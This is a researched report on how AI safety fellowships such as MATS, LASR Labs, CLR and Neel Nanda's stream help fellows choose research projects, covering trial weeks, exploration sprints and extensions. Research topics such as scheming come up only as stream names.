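Rocket and colleagues also thought that fellows in winter 2023–24 focused more on one publishable project than fellows the previous summer, some of whom had pivoted repeatedly. They based this partly on a survey about career obstacles. The number of fellows who saw their publication record as an obstacle rose during the summer programme and fell during the winter one. This evidence is indirect, because a publication record depends on much more than how often a fellow pivots, but it matched what staff had seen.

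### How streams choose projects

MATS described the eight streams below on its page for the autumn 2026 round, though it may have run others.

| Stream | How the fellow gets a project |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks for cyber defence | The mentors assign the direction, and the fellow has a lot of freedom in how to pursue it |
| Scheming, in which an AI system hides that it is pursuing its own goals | The mentors set the overall direction but had not settled the exact project when they advertised the stream |
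| Physical defences against engineered pathogens | The mentors offer a short list and discuss which project suits the fellow |
| Modelling the value of measures against pandemics | The mentor offers a short list but will also discuss the fellow's own ideas |
| Theory at the Alignment Research Center | The mentor and fellow decide together, based on the centre's goals and the fellow's preferences |
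| AI forecasting and governance | The mentors talk through project ideas with the fellow |
| Using AI for biosecurity | The fellow chooses, if the mentor agrees that the project is useful and viable |
| Safety research with Anthropic | Fellows hear pitches, try projects for about a week and state their preferences |

Mentors disagree about how much fellows should decide. Lee Sharkey, who studies how to reverse-engineer neural networks, won't tell fellows to work on a particular direction because he has found that their own motivation matters for good research (MATS, *Lee Sharkey*). He still wants projects to draw on a method his team developed, which narrows their choice. According to MATS, a mentor from Google DeepMind instead proposes concrete projects and tells applicants not to expect to work on their own idea. That mentor wants fellows to work in teams of two or three, which would be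 harder if everyone arrived with a different plan.

More freedom can also mean less technical help. The mentor who lets fellows choose their own biosecurity project offers strategic advice but will not debug code. This suits fellows who can already judge whether a method will work. In winter 2023–24, one fellow who got only a little value from mentorship told MATS that the overall direction had been "left quite open ended".

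Joint discussion tends to take longer than assignment. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of when people can justifiably trust AI systems, aimed to settle each fellow's topic by week two. In a stream on mathematical estimation, fellows try several problems and should be working almost entirely on one by the third week, according to MATS. They may reuse what they learn from the other problems, because all of them come from the same small area.

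Leaving details open until the start also lets mentors use recent information. The mentors researching scheming advertised a line of research and said they did not yet know what the project would look like in September. This would frustrate a fellow who needs to prepare, but the mentors could take account of models and papers released over the summer.

### The Anthropic pitch session

The Anthropic stream gives fellows the most structured way to compare projects. Applicants submit one application for all of its mentors. When the programme begins, Anthropic holds a session where researchers pitch projects, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try projects before they submit their preferences. The stream matches them to projects from the second week, taking into account their research interests and what they want from MATS.

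The person who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, gives most of the feedback and makes the main decisions at key milestones. Other mentors can join as co-mentors. These fellows can see what working on a mentor's idea is like before they choose a mentor, whereas Pivotal's applicants choose one months before they start.

MATS describes the trial week as time to "derisk" projects, which means looking early for problems that could make them fail. Suppose a mentor pitches a study of whether one AI model can spot flaws that another has hidden in code. A fellow could have a model write 20 flawed programs and run a simple automatic check on them. If the check finds every flaw, the question as posed is too easy, which a written proposal might not have revealed. The fellow can then suggest a harder version or rank another project first.

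The week takes up 10% of a ten-week programme, and fellows use some of that time on projects that other people end up doing. In summer 2026, when the session was part of a larger group of mentors called the "megastream", dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations presented projects, and a fellow could probably test only two or three of them properly in a week. A short trial may also favour projects that give quick results over those that need a lot of setup.

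### Neel Nanda's exploration phase

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. His MATS stream has its own application process, and much of the testing happens before the main programme begins.

Applicants for the 2025–26 cohort spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two more hours on a summary. Nanda offered a long list of suggested problems and asked applicants to write up what they had learned, including evidence for and against their hypothesis.

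About 32 people then joined a paid online phase from 29 September to 31 October 2025. For the first three weeks they worked part-time, reading, attending talks and doing small projects that lasted a few days. For the last two weeks they worked full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda offered about eight people places in the 12-week research phase, largely based on their sprint projects. That phase began on 5 January 2026.

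Unlike a proposal, the sprint shows Nanda how people respond when an experiment fails. It also shows the two partners whether they work well together and whether their idea produces anything interesting. In winter 2023–24, ten of 30 people advanced. The successful pairs continued their sprint projects in the main programme, which they began with two weeks of results and a mentor who already knew the work.

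Nanda says almost all of his recent fellows have published a conference paper as joint first authors. The exploration phase may have helped, but many of them might have published without it, because Nanda picks a small group of people who have already done good research for him. Choosing people by their sprint results may also favour ideas that happen to work within two weeks.

This process demands much more of applicants than most. Twelve hours is nearly twice the average that successful ERA applicants reported in 2023, and the work at that stage is unpaid. The online phase is hard to combine with a full-time job, and some people find the competition stressful. About three-quarters of those who reach the online phase don't advance to the research phase with Nanda.

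In the summer 2025 round, five people who did only the exploration phase found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. Arthur Conmy, another mentor at Google DeepMind, planned to interview people from the 2026 sprint Nanda could not take on.

The next round kept the same structure and again had about 32 places in the exploration phase and eight in the research phase. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gave an application deadline of 23 December 2025, an exploration phase from 2 February to 6 March 2026 and a research phase from 1 June to 21 August 2026. The gap between the phases grew from about nine weeks to twelve, which gives successful pairs more time to prepare but also leaves more time for other researchers to publish the same idea.

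### LASR Labs: a week of evaluating projects

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs is a full-time programme in which small teams write a technical paper with an experienced supervisor. Participants do not need to bring a project. They spend the first week comparing projects that LASR presents, then state their preferences, which staff use to form teams.

In 2024, LASR Labs participants spent the first of 12 weeks evaluating about 12 projects, leaving 11 weeks for the paper. LASR reported that everyone in the previous year's round got one of their top-rated projects. That suggests people can accept a limited choice if the list is varied enough, although LASR did not say how many projects each person could rate highly.

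For winter 2027, LASR Labs plans to have participants evaluate only a handful of projects in "week 0", the first week of the 13-week programme, which runs from 11 January to 9 April. Teams then have 12 weeks for their paper. The evaluation takes up about 8% of the programme, much as it did in 2024, when participants had less than half a day for each of 12 projects. If they evaluated five, they would have a full day for each, enough to read the most important earlier work and question the theory of change.

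LASR argues that equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, and that learning to tell which are promising often takes years. Newcomers won't gain that judgement in one week, but they can practise it on projects that are already developed enough to compare. They are also less likely to end up with a very poor project than if they had to invent one in the same week.

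The choice of project matters more because it commits a whole team. A team of four will spend 48 person-weeks on its paper, so four extra person-weeks of evaluation are worthwhile if they prevent even a modest number of bad matches. The drawback is that someone with a strong idea of their own has little chance to pursue it.

### CLR lets some fellows settle late

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gives fellows much longer to explore. According to CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship*, some past fellows began their main project more than a month after they arrived. On an eight-week programme, that leaves less than four weeks for it.

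This fits the fellowship's main purpose, which is to help fellows develop their careers by learning about risks of extreme suffering, improving their skills and testing whether research suits them. CLR says this often means putting learning and experimenting ahead of polished research. A fellow who tries two questions and finds that neither suits them may not produce a paper, but they have still learned something useful about their career.

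CLR gains from this too, because it can use the summer to see how people think about unfamiliar problems, and most of the researchers it hired over the last four years had been fellows. Fellows have also published work after leaving. Daniel Tan, who later joined CLR full-time, says he used the fellowship to develop work that became inoculation prompting, a method for limiting the unwanted traits a model picks up in training. However, CLR chose which former fellows to feature, and it does not say how many changed projects late or what happened to them.

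In 2026, fellows doing experimental work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) could take one of its suggested questions, propose their own or join a researcher's ongoing project, according to its *Summer Research Fellowship 2026*. Joining an existing project is probably the safest option for someone who changes direction in week five, since the code and data may already exist. Applicants who reached the third stage did a research test of about eight hours, for which CLR paid £350, so it had some evidence of how they worked before it gave them this much freedom.

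The same approach would be riskier for a fellow who needs a publication by the end of the summer or already knows they want a research career. They would gain less from testing their fit and lose more of the time they need to finish a piece of work.

### What an extension changes

MATS fellows can take longer to choose a project if they continue it after the main programme. MATS now offers funded extensions of six to 12 months. The table shows how much of their total time fellows spend choosing a project, including the five weeks that Boyd Kane's team spent exploring.

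| Total time | Two weeks choosing | Five weeks choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 17% | 42% |
| 12 weeks plus 6 months | 5% | 13% |
| 12 weeks plus 12 months | 3% | 8% |

Choosing a project used to take up a larger share of the total time, even with an extension. According to MATS, the 2024 extension lasted about four months after a ten-week programme, so two weeks spent choosing a project took up about 7% of the combined time.

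These percentages treat every week as equally valuable, which understates the disadvantage of choosing late. Fellows see their mentors less often during the extension, and many no longer work alongside the rest of their cohort. A fellow who spends two weeks choosing still uses up a sixth of the main programme, when help is easiest to get. Some of that help may improve the choice, but less is left for the research.

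The lower percentages also apply only to fellows who get an extension. MATS said in January 2026 that about 75% of fellows continued, and in August that it accepted more than 80% of those who applied for an extension. In winter 2023–24, only 36 fellows, or 57% of the cohort, had been accepted by the time of the review. Even at 75%, a quarter of fellows have only the main programme, and nobody knows in the first week who they will be.

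Choosing late may also make an extension harder to get. If the research plan is due in week six of 12, a fellow who explores for five weeks has about one week to produce something for reviewers to judge. The mentor will also have seen little of the final project, but may be impressed by how the fellow ruled out the alternatives. A fellow who commits to a weak project on the first day has more time to produce results, but may have less reason to ask for another year on it.
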